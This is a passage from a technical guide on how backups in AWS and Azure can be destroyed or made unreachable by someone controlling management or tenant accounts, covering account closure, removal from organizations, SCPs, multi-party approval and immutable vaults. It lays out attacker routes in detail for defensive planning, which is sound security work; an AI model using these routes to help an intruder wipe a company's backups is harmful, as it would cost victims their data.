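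The management account can also delegate administration of stack sets to a member account. That account may be a greater threat to stored backups than the delegated administrator for AWS Backup, although its title doesn't mention backups. A company reviewing access to its vaults should therefore list the delegated administrators of every service that can create roles or assign logins.

### Central root access

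The last route is central root access, which lets the management account perform certain root-user tasks in member accounts without signing in as their root users. A company has to turn the feature on, and it can delegate it to a member account. The name suggests complete control, but the tasks are narrow. The current documentation from AWS lists five policies, one of which must be attached to each session:

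| Policy | What the session can do in the member account |
|---|---|
| `IAMAuditRootUserCredentials` | Check whether the root user has a password, access keys or other credentials |
| `IAMDeleteRootUserCredentials` | Delete those credentials |
| `IAMCreateRootUserPassword` | Allow the root user's password to be recovered |
| `S3UnlockBucketPolicy` | Read, edit or delete the access policy of an S3 storage bucket |
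| `SQSUnlockQueuePolicy` | Read, edit or delete the access policy of a message queue |

None of these sessions can act on AWS Backup. Each lasts at most 15 minutes, according to AWS's *assume-root*, and CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records what happens in it. An SCP that denies all root activity also blocks these sessions, according to AWS re:Post, but the management account can edit that SCP.

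Two of the tasks could still matter for backups. Some companies keep extra copies in ordinary S3 buckets and rely on a bucket policy to prevent deletion. A session with `S3UnlockBucketPolicy` can remove that protection, although deleting the files would require a different login.

Password recovery gives broader access. According to AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts*, new accounts created in an organization have no root credentials by default. Once the management account allows recovery, anyone who can read the root user's email can set a new password and sign in as root. That login is not limited to 15 minutes or the five tasks, and it has full permissions except where SCPs and vault locks apply. The mailbox therefore needs as much protection as the account, and an administrator who runs both the organization and the company's email has everything needed to do this.

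### What an intruder can do to each type of vault

Someone who enters the backup account as an administrator can do everything described in the previous section. An organization-level administrator can also change the policies set above the account and enter other accounts in the organization, including one that holds the encryption keys. The table does not include closing the account.

| Vault in the backup account | Destroying stored backups | Blocking access to them |
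|---|---|---|
| Standard, no lock | Immediate | Deny restores with an SCP |
| Governance mode | Immediate, after removing the lock | Deny restores with an SCP |
| Compliance mode, grace period over | Only by deleting a customer managed key, after 7 to 30 days | Disable the key, or deny restores with an SCP |
| Air-gapped, AWS owned key | Not possible before retention ends | Deny restores with an SCP and stop sharing the vault |
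| Air-gapped, customer managed key in another account of the organization | Only by entering that account and deleting the key, after 7 to 30 days | Disable the key, or deny its use with an RCP |

As the last row shows, the management account can enter the key account by the same routes as the backup account, after detaching any SCP or RCP that protects the key. It cannot reach a key in a separate organization or an AWS owned key.

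Blocking access to an air-gapped vault is harder if the company has shared it with a recovery account in another organization. An SCP restricts only users and roles in the organization's own member accounts, so the recovery account could still restore from the vault. To prevent that, the intruder would have to enter the backup account and stop sharing the vault.

Sharing also creates a risk of theft. The owner of an air-gapped vault can share it with individual accounts in other organizations. An intruder with the right permissions could invite their own account, accept the invitation within the 12 hours allowed and restore the company's data there. The lock does not prevent this, because restoring a backup neither deletes nor changes it. A customer managed key held elsewhere protects better against this than an AWS owned key, because its policy must also allow the receiving account to use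 it.

With any type of vault, the intruder can also block new copies by removing the copy permission from the vault's access policy, and the lock does not prevent this either. The company would see failed copy jobs in production and would have until the last stored copy expired to restore the permission.

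## Closing or removing the AWS account that owns a vault

An administrator of the management account can use one command to close the AWS account that owns a vault, without signing in to that account and however well the vault is locked.

### From the closing command to deletion

The `CloseAccount` command takes one parameter, the 12-digit number of the account to close. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, it works only on member accounts, and only in organizations that have turned on all features, which SCPs also require. AWS tells customers that they don't need to delete anything in the account first.

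AWS closes the account in the background, so the command can return a success message before the closure finishes. The account's status is `PENDING_CLOSURE` for a few minutes, and then it changes to `SUSPENDED`. CloudTrail records a `CloseAccountResult` event when the closure succeeds.

In September 2025, AWS (2025) added a more detailed State field, in which a closed account appears as `CLOSED` and `SUSPENDED` means that AWS itself has suspended the account. AWS said it would keep the older Status field in its APIs only until September 9, 2026. A monitoring script that still looks for `SUSPENDED` could miss that the backup account has been closed.

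After closure, staff can sign in to the backup account only to view old bills and account settings or contact AWS Support. AWS says requests from other accounts should also fail, even if the closed account had given those accounts permission. Production's copy jobs should therefore start to fail, although closure can take several hours to reach every Region and service. Staff can no longer copy backups out of the vault to restore them elsewhere, so they lose access to all the backups at once, unless the company had already arranged another way into an air-gapped vault.

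Closing a different account can also make the backups inaccessible. If the vault's encryption key is in a central key account, the backup account has to send requests to that account to use the key, and those requests should fail once someone closes it. The recovery points would remain in the backup account, which is still open, but nobody could decrypt them. Ninety days after the closure, AWS would delete the key and everything else in the key account. AWS GovCloud, a set of Regions for US government work, has a similar dependency. Each GovCloud account is linked to one standard account, and closing the standard account closes both.

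During the 90 days after closure, which AWS calls the post-closure period, AWS Support can reopen the account, and AWS says the backups stay intact. If nobody reopens it, AWS deletes the vault's contents, even if Vault Lock was in place. This seems to conflict with AWS's statement that neither the customer nor AWS can delete backups early from a vault in compliance mode. However, the lock works inside an account, and closing the account gives AWS notice that the customer is ending its agreement for that account.

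When the post-closure period ends, AWS deletes everything in the account except CloudTrail trails and never reuses the account number. The account can take a few more days to disappear from the organization. The management account's event history then shows an `AccountDepartedOrganization` event with the departure method `CLEANED`, by which time the data can't be recovered.

A standalone account, which belongs to no organization, is harder to close. AWS offers no command or API for it, so someone has to open the account's page in the web console, choose "Close account" and type in the account number. According to AWS, only the root user sees that button. A script with stolen management account credentials can therefore close a backup account in the organization but not a standalone one. The root user of a member account can also use the console page, unless an SCP forbids it.

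The management account also has to be closed through the console. AWS's *Closing a management account in your organization* says the company must first close or remove every member account. It also says the organization and its policies disappear when the management account's post-closure period ends.

### A seven-year backup after closure

AWS gives the example of financial records, which a company may have to keep for seven years, or about 2,557 days. Suppose a backup with that retention period reaches a compliance-mode vault on January 15, 2027, and someone closes the backup account later that day.

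| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | 0 | Staff lose access to the vault, new copies start to fail, and AWS emails the root user |
| Early February 2027 | About 17 | AWS sends the bill for January 1 to 15 |
| February 14, 2027 | 30 | Deadline for paying any outstanding balance, if the company wants the account back |
| April 15, 2027 | 90 | AWS closes the account permanently and deletes the backup |
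| January 15, 2034 | 2,557 | The retention period would have ended |

AWS deletes the backup 2,467 days early, after less than 4% of its retention period. AWS would delete it on the same day whatever the retention period, even if that were 99 years.

To reopen a closed account, AWS requires full payment of any outstanding balance within 30 days of closure. In this example the last bill arrives in early February, which leaves about two weeks to pay it. If the company misses the deadline, then 60 days before AWS deletes anything, it may already have lost the chance to reopen the account. Companies that pay their bills automatically may never notice this deadline. But the management account pays for its member accounts, so a company that has lost control of the management account could miss the invoice or be unable to pay it in the usual way.

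To reopen a closed account, a customer normally signs in to it as the root user, chooses "Reopen Account" and enters the account number. But if the account belongs to an organization, AWS tells customers to submit the request from the management account. Services can then take up to 24 hours to return, and charges for the account's contents resume. AWS describes the backups as intact during the post-closure period, so the vault and its lock should return unchanged.

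An administrator who closes the wrong account can contact AWS Support the same afternoon and lose perhaps a day of copies. Reopening is harder after an attack, because AWS expects the request to come from the same account that sent the closing command. If an intruder still controls the management account, the company has to recover that account first while the 90 days run down. Customers who cannot log in can use AWS's general support form for account and billing problems. If the intruder has also closed the management account, the company would probably have to reopen it first.

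Whether a company recovers its backups depends mostly on how soon it notices the closure. Failed copy jobs should reveal it the next morning, and AWS sends a confirmation email to the root user's address. But few people may read that mailbox, and if an intruder has also stopped the copy jobs, there will be no failures to notice. A company that checks its backup account only once a quarter could miss the entire 90-day post-closure period, since a quarter lasts 90 to 92 days.

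Closing an account does not remove the root user's second authentication factor, so whoever holds the device should keep it for the full 90 days after closure. Keeping access to the root user's mailbox is just as important, because password recovery depends on it.

### When the root user's email depends on the closed account

The root user's email address can prevent a company from reopening a closed account if the address uses a domain registered in that account through Route 53, AWS's domain service. AWS's *Best practices for Amazon Route 53 domain registration* describes the sequence. Route 53 suspends the domain within five days of closure, and the domain's name servers stop answering. Email to every address at the domain then fails, including password recovery messages for the root user. Without those messages, nobody can sign in to reopen the account, which they would need to do to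 reinstate the domain. After 30 days of suspension, Route 53 deletes the domain permanently.

For the account in the timeline above, the email would stop by about January 20 and the domain would be gone by about February 19, almost two months before the backup would be. AWS says the situation cannot be repaired after that. AWS gives the same warning for member accounts, even though the management account submits their reopening requests.

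The schedule differs slightly by registrar, the company that records who owns a domain, but the email stops either way. Route 53 registers some domains with Amazon's own registrar and others with a firm called Gandi. AWS deletes domains held with Amazon's registrar after the 30 days, but releases those held with Gandi to Gandi when the account closes permanently.

A customer described this problem on AWS re:Post, in a post titled *Suspended AWS account root email broken because Route 53 domain stopped resolving*. AWS had suspended the account until the customer supplied identity documents, and would send the upload link only to the root user's address. That address used a domain registered in Route 53, and the domain had stopped working after the suspension, so the messages bounced. The customer had not closed the account, but the effect on the email was the same.

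AWS recommends either registering the domain in a separate account, such as the management account, or using an email address on a domain hosted outside AWS. Either option solves the problem after an accidental closure. The outside address is safer if an intruder gets into the management account, because the intruder could close the vault's account and also control a domain registered in the management account.

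A company should also check which account holds its main domain, even if it knows the backup account doesn't. Many companies use one domain for the root user email addresses of all their accounts. If that domain is in an ordinary member account, closing that account would stop root user email for every account in the organization within five days.

### How many accounts one administrator can close

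AWS limits how many accounts an organization can close in any 30-day period. The limit is 250 accounts or 20% of member accounts, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of 1,000. AWS does not raise it on request. For an organization with N member accounts, the number is

min(1,000, max(250, 0.2 × N)).

The 20% figure therefore matters only for organizations with between 1,250 and 5,000 member accounts. According to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot the "ConstraintViolationException" error when I close member accounts*, an organization with 500 accounts can close 250 in 30 days, and one with 2,000 can close 400.

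AWS also limits `CloseAccount` requests to an average of one every 20 seconds and allows only three closures in progress at once. The last column below is based only on the request rate, so actual times would be longer, particularly if each closure takes several minutes.

| Member accounts | 20% of them | Closures allowed in 30 days | Share of the organization | Shortest time to reach the limit |
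|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | All 60 | 100% | 20 minutes |
| 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 20% | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 6,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 17% | 5 hours 33 minutes |

The limit does not protect an organization with 60 member accounts. One administrator could close production, the backup account and the log account in a few hours or less, and the 90 days would start for all of them on the same day. In larger organizations, most accounts would still be open after the first month.

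The limit does little to protect the vault in any of them, because closing the backup account uses only one closure. A company with 6,000 accounts and a single backup account could lose every central backup copy while the other 5,999 accounts stayed open. The limit does help indirectly in a large organization, because an intruder who also wants to close the production accounts cannot do so quickly, and the accounts that stay open still have their local backups.

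AWS's general list of quotas and a troubleshooting guide for account closure still give an older, stricter limit of 10 accounts or 10% of member accounts, up to 1,000. Under that limit, the three organizations could have closed 10, 200 and 600 accounts. AWS described the old limit as a guard against accidental bulk closure and gave the example of an organization with 500 accounts, which could close 50, a fifth of what it can close now. A security team that relied on the older pages would expect an intruder to be able to close a sixth of a 60-account organization, but the intruder could close all of it.

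Closed accounts count toward the organization's account limit until they close permanently. This limit is 10 by default, and only the management account can request an increase. The limit could prevent a company from creating a replacement backup account during an emergency.

### Taking the account out of the organization

An account can also leave the organization and stay open, in which case AWS deletes nothing in it. AWS says that a destination account keeps its backups after leaving its organization, and a compliance-mode lock should stay in force.

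A backup account can stop being a member of its organization in three ways. The management account can remove it, a user in the backup account can make it leave, or the backup account can accept an invitation to join another organization.

| | Removal | Departure | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A user in the management account | A user in the backup account | Another organization's management account, then a user in the backup account |
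| Command | `RemoveAccountFromOrganization` | `LeaveOrganization` | `InviteAccountToOrganization`, then `AcceptHandshake` |
| Result | Standalone account | Standalone account | Member of the other organization |
| Account needs its own payment details first | Yes | Yes | No |
| An SCP can prevent it | No | Yes | Yes |

An account that becomes standalone needs a support plan, verified contact details, a verified phone number and a payment method. AWS does not collect all of these when a company creates an account inside an organization, so removing a typical backup account may fail until someone signs in to it and adds the missing information. A script that tried to remove dozens of accounts would probably fail on many of them.

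Direct transfer has no such obstacle. Before November 19, 2025, an account had to become standalone before it could join another organization. AWS then dropped that step, so an account can now move directly without its own payment details (AWS, 2025). An invitation expires after 15 days, and the user who accepts it needs permission to leave the old organization (AWS, 2025). The account then lands at the root of the new organization, outside any organizational unit. A closed account cannot be transferred, so a company cannot rescue a closed backup account this way.

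An account created inside the organization must be at least four days old before it can be removed or transferred, although seven days is still the figure in AWS's general list of quotas. No account can be removed or transferred while it is a delegated administrator for any AWS service, but the management account can end that role first with one more command.

The backups survive when the account is removed from the organization, but SCPs stop applying to it at once. AWS warns that users and roles in the account may then have more permissions than before. For a governance vault, this has the same effect as detaching the SCP that protected its lock. AWS also deletes the tags on the account, and the organization's central logging no longer covers it.

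When the account leaves the organization, new copies to the vault stop, and staff can no longer copy a standard vault's backups back to production to restore them there, because AWS Backup copies only between accounts in the same organization. Staff who normally sign in through IAM Identity Center may also lose access to the account, since it can lose services that depend on the organization.

However, AWS does not delete `OrganizationAccountAccessRole` when an account leaves an organization, and the role still trusts the former management account. An intruder in the management account could remove the backup account from the organization and then enter it through the role, with full permissions and no SCP to limit them. A company that moves its backup account out to separate it from the management account has to delete the role, or the management account can still get in.

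Removing an account from its organization can make a vault in compliance mode harder to destroy. Once the account is standalone, the old management account can no longer close it with a command, and someone would need to sign in as its root user to do so. But transferring the account to another organization gives that organization's management account all the powers the old one had, including `CloseAccount` and the ability to block access with SCPs. This is harmless when the company owns both organizations. If an intruder owns the second one, the intruder can close the account that holds the company's backups, and a request to reopen it would have to come from the intruder's management account.

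To undo a removal, the original organization has to invite the backup account back, and a user in that account has to accept. The company then has to move the account back into the right organizational unit and restore its tags. Undoing a hostile transfer would be harder, since the new organization could use an SCP to stop the account from leaving.

### Removals by intruders in 2026

In 2026, AWS's Customer Incident Response Team, which helps customers recover from attacks, described intruders who take over an account and then remove it from the customer's organization to escape the policies that restrict them. They need only a login with the `organizations:LeaveOrganization` permission, or a way to give themselves that permission. Some start with stolen root credentials, while others start with a weaker login and work up to the permission. AWS's *CIRT insights* stresses that the intruders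 exploit no flaw in AWS.

The company then quickly loses visibility into the account. The organization's CloudTrail trail stops recording events there, billing alerts no longer cover the account, and GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, stops sending findings to the central security account. The resources are still in the account, but the company may not know what is happening to them. According to the team, the account's departure may be among the last events that the central log receives.

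The team lists four events that a company should investigate unless they are part of planned work: `LeaveOrganization`, `AcceptHandshake`, `InviteAccountToOrganization` and `RemoveAccountFromOrganization`. An attempt to leave normally produces at least the first two, which suggests that many of these accounts move directly to another organization. `InviteAccountToOrganization` appears in the inviting organization's log, so the victim of an attack may never see it.

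The team does not say how many cases it has seen or mention backup accounts. The intruders it describes start inside a member account, so they have less power than an organization-level administrator, who can detach an SCP without removing any account from the organization. The report matters for backups because it shows that intruders understand how an organization protects its accounts and will remove an account from it if their login allows it. A backup account that depends on SCPs to protect a governance lock or prevent the deletion of encryption keys is exposed to this tactic.

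An SCP that denies `LeaveOrganization` stops an intruder in the member account from running the command, whichever login they have. The team calls it the control with the most effect for the least effort. AWS Backup's documentation recommends the same SCP for destination accounts to prevent data leaks.

### What the default SCP prevents

When a company creates an organization in the web console, AWS now turns on SCPs and attaches such an SCP to the root, denying every member account both `organizations:LeaveOrganization` and `account:CloseAccount`. AWS does this only for organizations created after July 10, 2026, and not for those created with a command or a CloudFormation template. Most companies with existing backup accounts therefore have to add the SCP themselves.

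The second action, `account:CloseAccount`, covers a member account that closes itself from its own account page. The management account uses `organizations:CloseAccount` instead, and adding that action to the SCP would not help because SCPs have no effect on users in the management account. The default SCP protects a backup account from its own administrators and from anyone who takes over one of their logins, including its root user.

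Where a company attaches the SCP also matters. AWS suggests applying it to production and development accounts but not to a separate "transition" organizational unit, where an account is moved before it leaves. This is convenient for companies that often sell or reorganize parts of their business, but it lets anyone allowed to move accounts lift the restriction without editing a policy. Attaching the SCP at the root prevents this, because it applies wherever the account moves within the organization. A backup account should rarely need to leave, so its SCP should stay at the root or have a second copy attached directly to the account.

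AWS is also testing a simplified way of using its cloud with a limited number of customers. In this trial, AWS manages the organization's policies. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* includes an SCP that denies closing the account, leaving the organization and accepting an invitation. Customers in the trial cannot change this SCP, so their administrators cannot detach it as they could an ordinary one.

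### Policies that deny closure in the management account

Restricting the management account requires an ordinary permissions policy attached to its users and roles. AWS gives two versions, one that denies closure of accounts listed by number and another that denies closure of any account with a particular tag, such as `AccountType` with the value `Critical`. Either would stop a routine script from closing the backup account by mistake, for example if a script that closes unused accounts has the wrong number in its list.

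The following table tests the default SCP and the list version together, for a backup account whose number is on the list.

| Attempt | Default SCP | Policy listing the backup account |
|---|---|---|
| A backup account administrator runs `LeaveOrganization` | Blocks it | No effect |
| The backup account's root user closes it in the console | Blocks it | No effect |
| A management account user with the policy runs `CloseAccount` | No effect | Blocks it |
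| The same user runs `RemoveAccountFromOrganization` | No effect | No effect |
| A management account user without the policy runs `CloseAccount` | No effect | No effect |
| The management account's root user closes the backup account | No effect | No effect |

The fourth row shows a gap in AWS's example policies, which deny only account closure. A company can fix this by adding `organizations:RemoveAccountFromOrganization` to the same policy. The last two rows are harder to fix because the policy covers only the users, groups and roles it is attached to. A new role in the management account starts without it, and it cannot be attached to the root user.

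The tag version is also weaker because an intruder who can change the tags on accounts can remove the `Critical` tag and then close the account, without editing any policy. Tags are more convenient in an organization that often adds accounts, because nobody has to update a list. For one or two backup accounts, the list is short and is the safer choice.

Anyone in the management account who can edit permissions can undo either version by detaching the policy or creating a role without it. The policy is therefore useful for logins that have some authority over accounts but none over permissions. A company could give its account-management scripts a role that can create and close accounts, attach the denial to that role, and reserve the right to change roles for two or three people who rarely use it. Someone who stole the scripts' credentials could then close many accounts, up to the quota,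 but not the one with the vault. Someone who stole a full administrator's credentials could remove the denial and close the backup account within about a minute, and the company would have 90 days to get it back.

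## Reaching an AWS vault after its account or organization is lost

When an intruder takes over or closes a backup account, the backups in a locked vault usually survive for the time being, but the company can't sign in to restore them. AWS notes that the same can happen if the intruder has root access to the organization's management account. Until June 2025, a company in that position had to go through AWS Support to recover its accounts.

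The owner of an air-gapped vault can now prepare for losing the account by sharing the vault with a second account, or by appointing a group of people who can open it to a second account later. Standard vaults offer neither option, so a company that uses only those still has to recover the lost account.

### Sharing a vault in advance

AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM) lets one account share resources with another. A user in the backup account enters the number of the account that should have access, and someone in that account accepts the invitation. The receiving account can then list the vault's backups and restore them.

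The owner has to name each receiving account, whether it is inside or outside the organization. AWS does not allow sharing with an entire organization or organizational unit, and a request to do so returns `OperationNotPermittedException`.

Anyone who controls the backup account, including an intruder, can end the sharing at any time. The receiving account can restore a shared backup to a running disk or database, but it can't copy the backup, so it can't store it as a backup with a retention period.

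Multi-party approval works the other way around. The recovery account asks for access when it needs it, and a team of approvers decides. AWS's *Administrator tasks* compares the two methods:

| | Sharing through RAM | Multi-party approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The vault's owner, in advance | The recovery account, when it needs access |
| Who can withdraw access | The owner, at any time | The owner can ask, but the team has to agree |
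| Restoring backups | Yes | Yes |
| Copying backups | No | Yes, within the recovery account's organization |
| Main use that AWS recommends | Ordinary data loss and restore tests | Suspected loss of control over an account |

### Setting up the approval team

AWS advises customers to keep the approval team in a recovery organization, which is a second AWS organization with its own management account. In the setup described in AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, an administrator first creates this organization, turns on IAM Identity Center in it and adds the approvers as users.

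AWS also suggests that the approvers log in through a different identity provider from the company's usual one. An identity provider is the service that stores staff logins and checks passwords. If the approvers used the company's main provider, an intruder who disabled it would also lock them out. The second provider can be small, since it only has to hold the approvers' logins.

The administrator then creates the team. According to AWS, it must have between 3 and 20 approvers and require at least two approvals. Each approver receives an invitation that expires after 24 hours. The team becomes active only if all of them accept, so a large team may need several attempts.

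Once the team is active, its approvers have to agree before anyone can change its membership or approval threshold, or delete it. The administrator who created it can only propose these actions.

Next, the administrator uses RAM to share the team (not the vault) with the backup account and with every recovery account that might need to request access. AWS warns customers to do this in advance. During an incident, only someone who can still sign in to the account that owns the team can share it.

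The production organization's management account also has to turn on multi-party approval in AWS Backup, using one of the three organization-wide switches described earlier. AWS lists this as a prerequisite, but its setup guide does not explain what happens to an existing team if someone turns the switch off, so a company should test this.

Finally, an administrator of the backup account assigns the team to the vault. The first assignment takes effect without a vote. After that, the current team must approve any request to replace or detach that team, according to AWS's *Requester tasks*.

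This makes it risky to postpone the first assignment. If a company creates an air-gapped vault without assigning a team, an intruder in the backup account could assign their own, and the company would need that team's approval to remove it. AWS publishes a sample SCP that allows only a named team to be assigned. It would stop an intruder in the backup account, but an organization-level administrator could detach it, so it is safer to assign the right team as soon as the vault exists.

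### From the request to the restore

Suppose the team has five approvers, and three must agree. A user in the recovery account opens AWS Backup and requests access to the vault by entering its Amazon Resource Name, a long identifier that contains the vault's Region, account number and name. Staff may be unable to look up this identifier after losing the backup account, so AWS advises storing it in several places, including offline.

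AWS then emails the approvers, who have 24 hours to vote. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a missing vote counts as a rejection. This request would fail if three of the five approvers were asleep, on vacation or no longer at the company. With a threshold of two, the request could succeed without them, but an intruder would need to deceive or impersonate only two approvers to open the vault.

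Approval teams also lose active members as people change jobs. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test votes that let an administrator check whether approvers still respond. AWS counts an approver as inactive if they miss two sessions or their login no longer works.

To vote, an approver signs in to a web portal, reads the request and enters a six-digit code that AWS emails them. AWS (2026) introduced these codes for multi-party approval in February, with a limit of 10 minutes and three attempts. In May, AWS (2026) announced that it now required them for votes on air-gapped vaults.

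AWS suggests giving approvers the portal's address through another channel in case the notification is late, but they still need the code sent by email. Closing the account that holds the company's main domain would cut off that email, as it does for root users, so approvers need mailboxes that don't depend on the production organization.

AWS also advises approvers to confirm by some other means, such as a phone call, that a request is genuine. An approved request lets the recovery account read all the company's backups, so a careless vote could give a thief access to them.

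When the third approval arrives, AWS Backup creates a restore access backup vault in the recovery account. This vault is a view of the air-gapped vault and holds no data. When a user restores a backup from it, AWS Backup reads the recovery point in the air-gapped vault. Deleting the view therefore destroys no backups, and a vault lock does not prevent the deletion.

The process can still fail at this stage if the vault uses a customer managed key whose policy does not let AWS Backup use it from the recovery account. The restore access vault then enters a `FAILED` state, and new requests return `LimitExceededException` until someone in the recovery account deletes that vault. Someone also has to correct the key's policy. If the key is in an account the company has lost, the team's approval is useless. An AWS owned key avoids the problem, as does a key in the recovery organization with a correct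 policy.

Once the recovery account has access, an intruder in the backup account can ask to withdraw that access, but the approvers have to agree. They also get an email about the request, which may be the first sign that an intruder is trying to block the recovery.

### What a management account can do to a team it hosts

AWS also describes a simpler design in which the approval team, the recovery account and the backup account are all in one organization. It works against an intruder who controls only the backup account. At launch, AWS wrote that even an intruder with root access could not prevent recovery through the team. That does not hold for an intruder in the management account that hosts the team, who has several ways to interfere:

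| Action in the hosting management account | Does the team have to approve? | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the IAM Identity Center instance | No | Approvers cannot open the portal or vote |
| Stop sharing the team with the recovery account | AWS lists no vote | The recovery account should no longer be able to request access |
| Cancel a pending change to the team | No | The company cannot replace missing approvers |
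| Close the recovery account, or deny restores there with an SCP | No | The recovery account cannot restore |
| Delete the active team | Yes | AWS Backup removes the team's link to the vault and any restore access vaults |

Deleting the Identity Center instance does the most damage. AWS's *Disable Multi-party approval* notes that the organization's active teams stop functioning. To repair a team, the company has to create a new instance, assign new approvers and open a case with AWS Support. AWS's *Troubleshooting* asks for the identifiers of the team and of a failed vote, a statement of the business impact and an updated list of approvers. AWS reviews the case before it provides instructions, so the company again has to wait for AWS Support, which the team was supposed to make unnecessary.

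An intruder might prefer to impersonate the approvers. If Identity Center manages their passwords, its administrator can reset them and sign in as each approver. AWS's *Set up Multi-party approval* (2025) strongly recommends an external identity provider for this reason. The intruder would also need access to the approvers' email to read the codes sent there.

If the team is in a recovery organization, the production management account can't take any of the actions in the table. The recovery organization's management account can take them instead, so different people should run it, with different credentials. That account has no authority over the production organization, so an intruder who controls only the recovery organization can block recovery through the team but can't delete the backups. To do both, an intruder would also need to attack the production organization.

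The approval team protects the recovery account's access to the vault, but its approval is not required for anything the production management account does to the backup account, including closing it.

### After the backup account is closed

Multi-party approval continues to work for 90 days after someone closes the account that owns the vault. AWS says that a recovery account can restore or copy the backups during that period, but that they then become inaccessible, even with approval.

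AWS documents this access only for multi-party approval, so a company should assume that RAM sharing ends when the backup account closes.

Suppose someone closes the backup account on day 0. The company notices the failed copy jobs on day 1 and requests access from the recovery account, and the approvers agree on day 2. Staff then have about 88 days to retrieve what they need. The restore access vault only displays the original data, which AWS will delete on day 90, so it is not a second copy.

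Restoring a backup into the recovery account creates a live resource from its contents. This is the right way to bring production back, but preserving every old backup this way is expensive. A company with 40 databases and 35 daily backups of each would have to run 1,400 databases to keep them all.

The recovery account can use the restore access vault to copy recovery points to one of its own vaults or to another account in the recovery organization. Each copy is a separate recovery point in a vault that the recovery organization controls, so it survives the deletion on day 90.

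A backup plan can't schedule copies from one air-gapped vault to another, so staff would have to start all 1,400 copy jobs on demand, probably with a script. It makes sense to copy the newest backup of each database first, which takes 40 jobs, and then any records that the company must keep by law. AWS also allows copies to a standard vault if a customer managed key encrypts them, but staff would need to lock that vault themselves.

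AWS suggests that staff try to reopen the backup account while they copy the backups. Reopening it would keep the original backups, but if that fails, the copies may be the only ones left.

### Why ordinary copy jobs cannot cross organizations

AWS Backup copy jobs work only within a single organization, so they cannot copy every backup to the recovery organization each night. Nightly copies would be simpler, because nobody would have to rescue anything after an attack.

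A customer describes running into this rule in an AWS re:Post question, *AWS Backup - Copying backups across accounts in separate AWS Organizations*, after trying almost every setting that might have allowed the copy. The customer created an air-gapped vault in a recovery organization and used RAM to share it with a production account in another organization, where it appeared in the list of shared vaults. They then turned on cross-account backup in both organizations and, for testing, changed the vault's policy to let anyone copy into it.

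The nightly backup to a local vault succeeded, but the copy to the recovery organization failed with the message "Both source and destination account must be a member of the same organization." Changing the encryption key did not help, and the answer on the site confirmed that AWS Backup does not support copies between organizations. The list of shared vaults was misleading because sharing a vault lets another account restore from it but not copy into it across organizations.

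In a support article on the same error, AWS tells customers to move one of the accounts into the other's organization. Doing this with a recovery account would remove the separation the company wanted.

A restore access vault avoids the rule because the recovery account runs the copy job and the destination is in that account's own organization. Access lasts until the team agrees to withdraw it, so a company could also copy backups this way before any emergency, although AWS recommends it mainly for suspected attacks. Other tools can also make copies outside the organization.

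### Dependence on one Region

AWS creates and stores approval teams only in its US East (N. Virginia) Region. A company in Ireland can keep its production systems, vault and recovery account in Europe, but it still depends on the Virginia Region to request and approve access. If IAM Identity Center runs in another Region, a fault there can also keep approvers out of the portal.

A failure in Virginia matters less if the company can still sign in to its backup account, because a vault's owner can restore from it without the team. A failure is dangerous in the days after an attack, when the company has no other way to reach the vault. A vote that expires during the outage counts as a rejection, so staff would have to resubmit the request afterward.

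If the company also shares the vault through RAM and that access still works after an attack, it can start restoring without waiting for the approval team to vote. AWS's reference design uses both methods. A separate account, used to test restores and check the backups for damage, has access through RAM, and multi-party approval is for cases where the company has lost the backup account or the whole organization.

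## Azure: tenant administrators, subscriptions and locked vaults

On Azure, a company can keep its backups in a separate subscription. That subscription still belongs to the company's tenant, so a Global Administrator can take control of both production and the backups. The damage they can then do depends on how the company has set up each vault and, in some cases, on the vault's region.

Azure Backup has two types of vault. According to Microsoft's *Azure Backup*, a Recovery Services vault holds backups of virtual machines, file shares, and SQL Server or SAP HANA databases that run on virtual machines. A Backup vault holds backups of disks, PostgreSQL databases and blobs, which are files in Azure's general-purpose storage. Many companies need both types, and Microsoft does not protect them equally.

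### Immutable vaults and write-once storage

A vault's immutability setting can be disabled, enabled, or enabled and locked, and only the locked state is permanent. In the enabled state, Azure Backup rejects requests that would destroy protected recovery points, but Microsoft notes that a user with the Backup Contributor role can turn the setting off. Locking also turns on write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions at the storage level, so the backups' protection no longer depends only on the backup service checking each request. Microsoft made this storage generally available in November 2024.

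A user can lock a vault only after creating it, according to Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations*. The enabled state therefore works as a trial period but, unlike the grace period on AWS, it has no end date. If a company forgets to lock the vault, a single stolen login could put its backups at risk.

According to Microsoft, administrators can still stop protecting a machine, lengthen retention and change the backup schedule in a locked vault. An intruder could schedule new backups less often without stopping them.

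The customer also chooses how long immutability lasts. By default, each recovery point stays immutable for as long as the backup policy keeps it. The customer can instead set a fixed number of days for the whole vault, which costs less because older backups can be deleted. Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 180 days, sets immutability to 30 days and locks the vault. About 150 of its 180 backups are no longer immutable, and an administrator can delete them. Anyone auditing a locked vault should therefore check which option it uses.

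Immutability does not cover operational backups of blobs, files and disks, which Azure keeps near the source data for quick restores.

### Can Microsoft open a locked vault?

Microsoft calls its vault lock irreversible, as AWS does with compliance mode, but Microsoft staff have given customers conflicting answers about whether the company can make exceptions.

In April 2025, a customer asked in *Vault immutable and locked* (Ty, 2025) how to delete a locked vault. The accepted answer was to contact Azure support, which would involve the backup product team and require the customer's consent. That month, another customer reported in *Deleting an Immutable, vault-locking enabled Recovery Services Vault in Azure* (MathieuVandenHautte, 2025) that Microsoft Support had confirmed it considers such requests case by case, with no guarantee. Someone replied that this defeats the purpose of immutability.

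In February 2026, a Microsoft staff member told marcj (2026), in *Need to have help removing immutability lock*, that even Azure Support could not remove a lock. Six days later, marcj wrote that they had needed to contact support, without saying what support did. In March, another staff member told Aviv (2026), in *Unable to delete Backup Instance/Vault due to Immutable Lock*, that removing the lock required the customer's authorization and behind-the-scenes work by Microsoft. The staff member expected Aviv to be able to delete the vault after April 28.

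These answers suggest that Microsoft can sometimes delete a locked vault if the customer agrees. An intruder with a stolen administrator login could impersonate the customer, so the lock's protection may depend partly on how carefully support staff check who is asking.

### Soft delete

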